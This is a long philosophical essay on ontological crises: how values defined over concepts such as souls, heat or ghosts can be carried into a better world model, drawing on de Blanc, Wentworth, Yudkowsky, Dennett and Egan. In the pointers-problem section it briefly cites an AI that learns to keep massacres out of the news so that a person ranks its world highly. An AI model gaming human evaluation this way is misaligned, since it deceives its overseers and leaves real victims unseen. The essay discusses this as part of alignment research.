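Ku's procedure replaces each expression in a brain with its extension, but some expressions refer to nothing. For example, a theory of content might determine exactly what a man means by "soul", and the true physics might contain no souls, even though his utility function assigns them a large number.

### Souls, solid tables and free choices

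Suppose the man wants his wife's soul to outlive her body, wants to leave his daughter a solid oak table, and wants to see her choose a career freely. If a complete description of the world mentions only fields and particles, the words "soul", "solid" and "free" do not appear in it.

The physicist Arthur Eddington made the table example famous in 1928 by contrasting the solid table he wrote on with the table of physics, which is mostly empty space. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that we learn the word "solid" from things like tables, so physics can explain their solidity but can't show that they lack it. Her reply works well for tables, because physics accounts for nearly everything people want from a solid table, but less well for the man's other two concepts.

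| Concept | What physical things still do | What nothing in physics does |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Resist a hand and hold up plates | Fill space without any gaps |
| Free choice | Follow from the chooser's own reasons | Begin without any earlier cause |
| Soul | Think, feel and make someone the person they are | Outlive the body |

A reader of Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) pointed out that valuing something that isn't real is a much harder problem than valuing something that merely isn't fundamental. A table is real, though it consists of smaller things, whereas a soul that outlives the body would have to exist in addition to the smaller things, and no such soul exists.

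How an empty concept affects a decision depends on the form of the utility function. If a woman values the total happiness of ghosts, that total is 0 whatever she does, so it cancels out when she compares her options and she decides by her other values. If she values their average happiness, the calculation divides 0 by 0 and has no answer. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change, until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one of particles. The robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects as input and the new model doesn't provide one.

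### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described the general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, not the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables rather than their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that he is living happily, although she will never find out.

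These two claims are hard to combine. The variable belongs to a person's model, which may be wrong, but whether the person's values are satisfied is supposed to depend on how things really are. The pointers problem is to identify which things in the world, or in somebody else's model of it, correspond to the variables in the person's model, if any do. A helper who adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's utility depends on.

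Judging each possible world by the picture of it that the person would form runs into the same problem as the forged letters. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that massacres should be kept out of the news.

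In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only understand it as a single condition, and an AI's more accurate model contained the separate problems and no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that they are cured, and it would help them less if it used their cruder model.

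Demski suggests letting the people the AI is helping set the standard. They can't follow the AI's model, but they can judge whether its estimates track depression, just as a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of her illness more than her own. This works if people have some idea of what tracking the thing better would involve, but someone who believes in ghosts may have no idea what tracking them better would involve in a world without ghosts.

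### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a mechanical way to carry a utility function from one model to another. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology, or account of what exists, in which its old goal is undefined. De Blanc's example is an agent that is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the motion of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not mention atoms.

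His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. Both models must have the same possible actions and observations.

1. Choose a map that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. Choose a second map in the opposite direction.
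2. Predict the result of an action directly with the new model. Then predict it by a detour, which means translating the starting state into the old model, applying the old model's rules and translating the result back.
3. Measure how far the two predictions differ, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Do the same for predictions made in the old model with a detour through the new one, and for what the agent would observe.
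4. Keep the pair of maps with the smallest total difference.
5. Give each new state the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows the best result from ten runs of a computer search. The agent's actual goal was to stand at the right end. The last column adds an invented goal that gives the four old squares utilities of 0, 4, 8 and 10.

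| New square | Old counterpart | Utility, original goal | Utility, invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect, but the match is imperfect. A step right from the middle of the new corridor is certain to reach square 4. The detour translates the middle square into old square 2 or 3, moves each one step right and translates back, which gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36. The divergence is therefore −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, compared with 0 for a perfect prediction. No pair of maps reduces all of these divergences to 0.

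De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change. Its search can also stop at a pair of maps that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

A more serious defect comes from his deliberate requirement that the method use only the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. Suppose a woman thinks her house is quiet when her grandfather's ghost is at peace and creaks when it is restless. She then learns that the wind makes the house creak. If calm and windy weather alternate just as she thought the ghost's moods did, the models have the same structure and the method matches them perfectly. Her wish for her grandfather to be at peace becomes a wish for calm weather. The method can't show that the ghost has no counterpart in the new model, because it translates every new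 state into old ones.

Structure can also fail to determine which translation is correct. Suppose an agent hopes that a distant stranger is well, but can neither observe nor affect the stranger's health. If the stranger is as likely to fall ill as to recover, a map that swaps "well" and "ill" gets the same score as one that doesn't. Newman's objection to Russell applies here too, to the part of the model that the agent can't observe.

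A reviewer of Wentworth's essay proposed giving the agent one permanent starting model, on which its utilities are defined, and requiring every hypothesis to come with a translation into that model. Each hypothesis then automatically has a utility. The agent can't consider a hypothesis without such a translation, so the starting model must be loose enough to fit many possible worlds. For instance, it could leave the number of ghosts open. Dai thinks that losing faith in God is a mild crisis for a similar reason, since a world of people and dumb matter is the believer's old world with the number of gods set to zero.

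### Translations that lose something

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) allows for concepts that are lost in translation. It treats concepts as directions in a space and communication as a linear map from one agent's space to another's. A philosopher and an engineer can exchange ideas such as validity or consistency with little loss. But most of the meaning is lost when the philosopher tells the engineer about qualia (how experiences feel), or when the engineer tells the philosopher about von Mises stress (a measure of how close loaded metal is to giving way).

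The philosopher's puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after every plank is replaced partly resembles the engineer's problem of replacing parts of a structure. Even so, pairs like this had an "outside fraction", roughly the share that the listener can't recover, of 84 to 90 per cent, close to that of pure jargon. De Blanc's method lacks such a measure of loss. But a large loss doesn't show whether a concept is empty or just unfamiliar to the listener. Von Mises stress, for example, is real and can bring down a bridge, even if the listener has never heard of it.

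*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) applies a similar idea to incommensurability, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for the failure of rival scientific schools to express each other's claims fully. It describes this as a partial map between two subjects' representations. The map is meant to put one subject's state into a form the other can use, without making their meanings the same. A helper could use such a map, but the translation can keep everything the helper needs for its own predictions and still lose a distinction the other person cared about.

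### Rescuing a utility function

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that we should, by default, keep valuing things after we learn what they consist of. He imagines people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, as well as to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people could decide that heat doesn't exist, and despair. Or they could conclude that the water in the kettle was hot all along, and transfer their feelings about heat to the moving particles.

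According to Yudkowsky, people who say heat doesn't really exist agree about the particles with people who say it does. They are in effect recommending, rather than describing the universe, that people stop caring about warmth unless it is a basic ingredient of physics. He thinks this demand is unreasonable, because nothing could have guaranteed that physics would match the categories people are born with.

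Yudkowsky doesn't claim that logic forces anyone to agree. A person who has stopped valuing warmth is consistent, and so is one who values particle motion as warmth, and neither has a reason to become the other. His argument is for people who are still confused, and he expects most of them to find valuing particle motion as warmth more attractive once they see both options.

Looking for the nearest counterpart can go wrong if the person's concept already contains a mistaken theory. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, caloric. Suppose someone had concluded that caloric made warmth good. The nearest thing to an invisible fluid might be electricity, but it would be silly to start valuing electricity. Yudkowsky recommends rescuing the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. He gives the same advice to someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then loses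 faith. He leaves open how far back to go. Belief in equal souls, for example, helped produce the conviction that slavery is wrong, and few people would want to discard the conviction along with the theology.

Heat is an unusually favourable example, because moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do. For the man who wants his wife's soul to outlive her, the nearest real counterparts may be her letters and other people's memories of her, which do only some of what a soul was supposed to do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is no orange juice in the fridge. Offering the lemonade may be kind, but it would be wrong to say that he got what he asked for.

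### Water and phlogiston

Philosophers of science have encountered the same choice in the history of scientific terms. In the 1780s, chemists discovered that water is a compound, not an element. They kept the word and changed the theory. Earlier in the century, many chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things take up oxygen instead, and chemists eventually concluded that phlogiston did not exist.

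The main theories of reference have trouble explaining why "atom" still refers to something, although its original description was wrong, while "phlogiston" refers to nothing. If a term refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind, "phlogiston" is empty, but so is "atom", because the people who introduced the word thought atoms were indivisible. If a term refers to whatever caused people to introduce it, "water" and "atom" still refer, but "phlogiston" may refer to oxygen, which plays a large part in the burning that phlogiston was meant to explain. David Lewis held that a theory's term refers to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, as long as it comes close enough. This gives sensible results, but it doesn't specify how close is close enough.

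A term can also refer to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley described breathing the gas, and to nothing when he meant air with its phlogiston removed.

"Soul" seems to behave in the same way. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), by Jozdien, imagines an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. If you explained at length why souls are the wrong thing to ask about, he would probably walk away. You could instead answer the question he was getting at, which is presumably whether animals can suffer in a way that matters. "Soul" has a good counterpart in his question but none in the widower's prayer that his wife's soul has survived. An interpreter who used one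 translation of "soul" for every purpose would be wrong about one of the two men.

A commenter on Jozdien's essay doubted that the modern helper is in a better position, because ideas such as moral status and subjective experience may be as confused as the idea of a soul. The helper should therefore be careful about replacing the altruist's concept permanently.

### What decides for a value

Chemists could disagree about whether "phlogiston" referred to oxygen or to nothing and still predict the same results. But two people trying to help someone who cares about souls will do different things if they disagree about what "soul" refers to. The facts determine which parts of a concept's role are still filled by something in the world, but not which of those parts mattered to the person. The man's table still gives him what he wanted if he wanted it to hold plates, but not if he treasured it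 as a piece of matter without gaps.

The answer is therefore partly a value judgement, but the helper need not be the one who makes it. Demski points out that a person's beliefs and values may already cover the possibility that there are no ghosts. If a believer gives that possibility some credence, her utility function has to rank outcomes without ghosts. A helper can use this ranking, which is a fact about her values, without translating "ghost".

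This doesn't help someone who has no settled response, or doesn't trust the one she has. Demski imagines a person who justified honesty, diligence and family loyalty by the need to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. When she learns there are no ghosts, she might keep all of these values and drop the explanation, or drop the values too and live for pleasure. She might also try to work out which of them she would have held anyway. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to choose. Ku's proposal would use her higher-order utilities, but they may not cover this choice, or she may have stated them in terms of ghosts as well.

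Dai is less hopeful than Yudkowsky. He thinks people currently avoid the problem by keeping their everyday model of selves, other people and objects, and consulting physics only when they need a better prediction, so they never have to say which movements of particles count as pain. Because evolution built the everyday model piecemeal, there may be no translation into physics principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral rules. This is a real possibility for concepts such as the self, but there is still hope of translating others, such as the concept of a table.

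The role of values also matters for whether a machine could learn to translate automatically. *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* raises a puzzle about a system that learns to translate from a limited set of human answers to factual questions. If good translation requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear how the system acquired that understanding, since none of the questions were about values. It might have learned something about values from the questions, because people tend to name the distinctions they care about. But the questions would probably not help with cases like the ghosts, where people haven't yet decided what they care about.

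### Ku's given ontology

Ku's theory avoids part of de Blanc's problem because it builds contents out of sensations and causes. "The cause of this feeling of warmth" refers to moving particles whether or not the person believes in caloric. But the AI must know what the causes are. In the discussion under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku said that the initial version takes the ontology of the world as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the model the AI has inferred.

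That is a large assumption. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an AI whose goal is to make diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even this exact definition may fail, because we might not know what our universe is fundamentally made of. If the AI's model changes, Ku's procedure would have to work out every extension again, and some might turn out to be empty.

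A commenter on Ku's summary also objected to the step that combines different people's preferences. Ku described this step as finding a centre of gravity between their utility functions, and the first version used only rankings of outcomes. According to the commenter, the distances between rankings depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we merge two outcomes because everyone regards them as the same, the distances change, and the compromise may change too.

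For example, suppose thirteen villagers can have a park, a school or a road. Five rank them park, school, road; four rank them school, road, park; and four rank them road, park, school. Suppose also that the compromise is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a villager orders a pair of outcomes the other way. Now suppose we list the road twice, as a road that opens on a Monday and a road that opens on a Tuesday, although nobody cares about the day.

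| Possible compromise | Disagreements, road listed once | Disagreements, road listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Park, school, road | 16 | 28 |
| School, road, park | 18 | 27 |
| Road, park, school | 18 | 32 |

If the list includes one road, the village builds the park. If it includes two, the village builds the school and the park drops to last place, even though the villagers' preferences are the same in both cases.

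Ku could merge outcomes that everyone regards as equal, but a single villager with a faint preference for Mondays would separate them again. Adding up utilities instead of comparing rankings would help more. If each villager's utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the AI picks the outcome with the highest sum, listing the road twice makes no difference. Ku's planned switch to preferences between gambles would provide these utilities.

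The sums still depend on which outcomes the ontology counts as possible. Suppose Ann gives the park a utility of 1 and the road 0, and the AI then adds a flood to the possible outcomes. Ann thinks the flood is ten times as far below the park as the road is, so her utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, become 1 for the park, 0.9 for the road and 0 for the flood. Her influence on the choice between the park and the road falls to a tenth of what it was, even if a flood will never happen.

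## Whether there is a fact about content, and how to act when several interpretations remain

Sugar, a sweet taste and energy-rich food are all still candidates for what i1 means, and each is supported by a respectable theory. Perhaps one of these theories is right and nobody has yet shown which. Some philosophers think instead that nothing about the animal makes one candidate correct and the others wrong. The dispute matters to a helper, because more research can identify the correct candidate only if there is one.

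### Content as something to be found

A realist about content thinks that what a state means is a fact about the animal, like its blood group. According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025), a tenet of realism is that content doesn't simply come from our interpretation.

The main argument for realism, which Shea defends, is that content explains behaviour. Suppose the animal has often found sugar in white bowls, and now walks round a fallen branch to reach a white bowl that turns out to be empty. A description of its nerves and muscles explains every step, but not what this trip has in common with earlier ones, which took other routes and used other muscles, or why this one counts as a failure. Saying that the animal thought there was sugar in the bowl explains both.

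Orlandi (2026), *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reviews a book by the philosopher Frances Egan, who rejects realism. Orlandi also asks how those who doubt realism can explain why our descriptions of beliefs work. When we say that a woman believes it is raining, we pick out whatever in her head leads to rain-related behaviour, such as reaching for an umbrella, and not whatever makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain why the description works by saying that something in her head really does represent rain.

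These are good reasons to think that contents aren't entirely up to us, but weaker reasons to think that contents are exact. Sugar, sweetness and energy occurred together on the animal's earlier trips, so all three candidates explain its successes equally well.

If realism is right, the brain has values whether or not anyone can work out what they are. A helper who can't tell whether the brain values sugar or a sweet taste is then like a doctor who doesn't know a patient's blood group.

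### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance McGregor and colleagues formalised, defended a milder realism. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how we work out what a creature ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way over a wide range of cases. Whether the predictions succeed doesn't depend on our wishes, so he considers beliefs objective, though only someone who uses the method can see them.

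Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no power to predict anything we didn't already know. We could say that it stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we would have chosen those beliefs to fit what it does. The same objection works against the interpretation on which the animal believes that doing anything other than what it does would ruin everything.

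He also imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict the finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. If they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss something real. This is one answer to the commenter who asked June Ku, "better explanation for whom?"

Dennett thought that radically different interpretations with equal support were possible in principle but practically negligible for human beings, because richer connections to the world rule out more interpretations. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had eyes that recognised shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would be very hard to find any other setting in which it would work. This argument is persuasive for states that have many such connections,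 but less so for what the animal wants for young that it never sees.

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took the possibility of rival interpretations more seriously. He describes a picture of 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer if there aren't too many exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Two people can then find different patterns in the same noisy data and disagree about which parts are noise.

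In Dennett's main example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella's behaviour. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each sometimes predicts her behaviour wrongly and attributes the error to noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Dennett says, Brown's interpretation was not necessarily better, because Jones's may predict just as well over the long run. He concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns", and that choosing between them would be up to the observer. He rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius because Brown and Jones would place different bets about what she will do.

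Dennett grants that a closer look at the moments before Ella's death would favour Brown, but says that anyone who looks that closely has stopped interpreting her beliefs and started studying her design or physics. This is a weak defence against a project like Ku's, which can use all of this detail. The detail would probably settle many disputes like the one about Ella. It would not settle the dispute over the bowl, because interpretations A and B predict the same behaviour from the animal.

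On this view, a brain has values in roughly the way that a noisy picture has a pattern. Competent observers will usually find the same one. When two interpretations are equally good, anyone who calls one of them "the" utility function of the brain has chosen between them.

### Egan's gloss

Egan goes further in *How to Think about Mental Content* by separating the mathematical content of a brain state, the number it stands for in a computation, from its cognitive content, the thing in the world we say it represents. Her examples come from research on vision and movement. To reach for a cup, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the cup. A mariner who knows the way from port to his ship and from port to some buried treasure can do the same subtraction to find his way from the ship to the treasure. The mathematical description of the subtraction doesn't refer to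 hands, cups or ships.

Egan thinks a scientific theory of such a system needs the mathematics, the physical states that carry it out and some general facts about the creature's surroundings. For instance, early vision calculates how sharply light changes across the retina, and in our world sharp changes usually mark the boundaries of objects. Together, these facts explain how the creature sees boundaries. Egan calls the further claim that a brain state represents an edge an "intentional gloss" on the theory. The gloss connects the theory with the ability we wanted to explain, and it lets us call some of the brain's responses mistakes.

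She illustrates the freedom this leaves with a story about two planets. The same kind of visual system responds to edges on Earth and to shadows on the other planet, where light behaves differently. A textbook author who sells on both planets revises the book to say that the system represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. The new edition is just as accurate as the old one, but sales on Earth fall because readers there want to know about edges.

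Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends this account to everyday talk about beliefs. In a comment under her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she applies the idea to the frog. We may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the signal helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. In *Content is pragmatic*, she raises a similar objection to Nicholas Shea's theory, saying that it arrives at determinate contents only by appealing to the interpreter's purposes.

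On Egan's view, every number in the bowl example would stay the same, including state i1's credence of 0.6 and utility of 10, but "sugar" would be a gloss on i1. Strictly speaking, the brain would have a utility function over its own internal states, and no further fact would settle which conditions in the world that function ranks.

This gives a helper a difficulty that a vision scientist doesn't have. The scientist begins with an ability that the creature plainly has, such as reaching for a cup, and chooses contents that explain its success. In the bowl example, the helper is still trying to find out what would count as success. A helper could choose "food" for the frog out of concern for its survival, but that concern is the helper's own.

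Orlandi isn't persuaded that uncertainty about what a frog's or toad's neurons represent supports Egan. Although we can't say exactly what they represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests alone decide what they represent. Orlandi compares the case to a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Orlandi also asks what change in how we describe beliefs would be like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, since saying that someone's belief is about rain seems much less arbitrary than choosing a temperature scale.

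A commenter on Egan's precis objected that to speak of a "prey-catching mechanism" is already to interpret the frog, so there is no neutral theory for the gloss to cover. Egan answered that we describe the ability to be explained in such terms, but the explanation need not use them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her realism about brain states and her pragmatism about their contents "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is Shagrir's device, which computes AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages. If our purposes help decide which grouping we use, they affect the mathematics as well as the gloss.

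Egan's argument seems strongest for choices like the one between "fly" and "food", which both fit the frog's history and anatomy. It doesn't show that "cherry" would do as well. Her own account gives a reason to reject "cherry", since it requires a gloss to fit what the state responds to and how the creature uses it.

### Different minds, different theories

There may also be no single theory of content that is correct for every mind. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that what gives a state its content is contingent and can vary between speakers and between kinds of mind. Kripke and Burge drew their conclusions from the facts that we let a name's reference depend on the chain of people who passed it on, and that we accept correction from experts about arthritis. Creatures that did neither could have words whose meanings depended only on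 what was in their heads.

Cappelen and Dever also allow variation within a single language. Names might get their meanings in one way, and words like "and" in another. If brains are like this, evolutionary history might fix the content of hunger while the woman's reasoning about causes fixes the content of her concern for her son. That would explain why each theory of content works so well on the examples its proponents favour.

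This risks allowing absurd interpretations. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and when others object, he says that for rocks, meaning depends on the position of quartz crystals. They answer with an analogy. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without banks or jobs could have one if their bartering slowed down, but not merely because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, whatever fixes content has to be able to do what content does, such as helping to explain a creature's actions and to judge whether they are rational, and the position of the crystals does neither.

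They are mainly interested in AI systems, whose contents might not match any human concept. They point out that a rule against harming people would be of little use to a system with no concept of harm, though we might look for one of its concepts that plays a similar role.

Their suggestion implies that human and animal brains may contain values to read, but that no single method may work for reading all of them. A researcher who had confirmed a theory of content on hungry mice would have to check it again before applying it to a person's wish for a fair will.

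### Three ways to act

Suppose that two interpretations survive every test and a helper has to act today. Interpretations A and B of the bowl can serve as a numerical example, although B is a poor candidate in practice because of the mistake it attributes to the animal. The helper can put sugar, saccharin or cheese in the bowl. Under both interpretations, a fourth internal state stands for cheese and has a utility of 8. Suppose the helper thinks A is 70 per cent likely to be correct.

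| In the bowl | Utility under A | Utility under B | Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Saccharin | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Cheese | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing (the animal walks away) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Weighting the interpretations by their probabilities favours cheese, although neither ranks it first. But sugar beats cheese once the probability of A exceeds 0.75, so a helper who put it at 0.8 would choose sugar.

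A more cautious helper might do something only if every surviving interpretation ranks it above doing nothing. This helper also chooses cheese. But if there is no cheese, it lets the animal walk away, which is worth 5, while the helper who weighs the interpretations provides sugar, which is worth 7.6 on average.

Requiring agreement also lets a single interpretation block an action. If the cruel interpretation of the animal with the lever is still on the list, the helper can't feed the hungry young. The rule is therefore safe only after the principle of charity, or something like it, has ruled out the absurd interpretations.

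Trying to satisfy every candidate interpretation at once works much better with the candidates that philosophers seriously defend. Sugar is sweet, supplies energy, fires the taste receptors and turns on i1, so it satisfies the animal whichever of these i1 stands for. Saccharin and fat each satisfy only some of them. Similarly, helping the woman's son and letting him write to her himself would satisfy every candidate for what she wants. The helper can often avoid the dispute by providing the ordinary thing instead of a substitute. This stops working when the ordinary thing is scarce or harmful, as sugar is for a diabetic animal.

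The helper could instead offer all three foods and let the animal choose. Suppose it takes the sugar, as it did before. Under A it gets what it wants. Under B it has mistaken sugar for saccharin and gets something worth 2. Letting it choose is therefore worth 7.6, the same as giving it sugar. Free choice protects the animal from the helper's mistakes about what it wants, but the animal can still misidentify the food.

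### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Adding utilities across interpretations assumes that they share a scale. In the bowl example, they arguably do, because the same internal state supplies the 10 under both A and B. But rival interpretations can assign different numbers, as the original and transformed versions of Jeffrey's theory do. When the helper was deciding whether to keep the animal at an empty bowl for a chance of sugar, staying was worse for the animal by 2 on the original numbers and better by 3.5 on the transformed ones.

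If the helper gives the two versions equal weight, keeping the animal there is better by 0.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.75. But we could halve all the transformed utilities without changing the preferences they represent. The gain of 3.5 would then fall to 1.75, and keeping the animal there would be worse by 0.125. We can't tell from the animal's behaviour which scale to use.

We could rescale both sets of utilities to run from 0 to 1. The loss is then 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 and the gain is 3.5 ÷ 45, or about 0.08, so the helper lets the animal go. But the answer then depends on the best and worst outcomes on the list, the same problem that arose when an unlikely flood reduced Ann's influence over the park.

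The rule of acting only where the interpretations agree needs no common scale, because it compares actions within each interpretation separately. But it depends on what counts as doing nothing. The two versions differ on whether the animal should stay, so under the same rule, a helper who normally leaves the gate open would let it go, and one who normally keeps the gate shut would make it stay.

The weights are a separate problem. A probability of 0.7 for interpretation A makes sense if there is a fact about what i1 means. If there is none, it is like giving a probability of 0.7 that a hill is a mountain when everyone already knows its height. The usual reason for maximising expected utility also no longer applies. Over many gambles, an outcome with a 70 per cent chance happens about seven times in ten, but an animal with an indeterminate desire does not turn out to want sugar on seven days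 out of ten.

The helper could still use weights to express how well each interpretation fits, or how much to favour satisfying each one. These weights would be partly a value judgement, and people who agreed about all the facts could choose different ones. Sometimes the choice wouldn't matter. For example, cheese beats both sugar and saccharin for any weight on A between 0.25 and 0.75.

Relying on agreement among interpretations is better justified when no fact decides between them than under ordinary uncertainty. The boundary of baldness is vague, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw it. Likewise, if an action improves things on every acceptable interpretation, the helper can call it an improvement without choosing one.

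We can also still assign probabilities to events. Ella's friend may be unable to tell whether Brown or Jones understands Ella better, and there may be no fact about it, but there is a fact about whether Ella will be alive in the morning. The friend can judge how likely the danger is and visit her that evening, since a visit is little trouble even if there was no danger.

If a person can talk, the natural solution is to ask her what she wants. If she says she wants sugar, her answer rules out interpretation B only if she means by "sugar" what her neighbours mean, and assuming that already involves interpreting her. In practice, helpers can usually ignore this problem, for the same reason that the linguist can ignore rabbit stages.

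In practice, answering a question often requires more detail than a desire contains. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. People often have to say what they want in order to get it, and may have to be more specific than they had any reason to be. Dennett adds that once they have said it, they acquire an interest in getting exactly that.

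Asking the person can be good when there was no fact to find, because the answer gives them a definite desire that they, not the helper, have settled. But the helper chose the question and may read too much into the answer. Suppose a man who only wants something sweet has to choose between cane sugar and beet sugar, and he picks cane. A helper who records this as one of his values may later refuse him beet sugar, even though it would have satisfied him.
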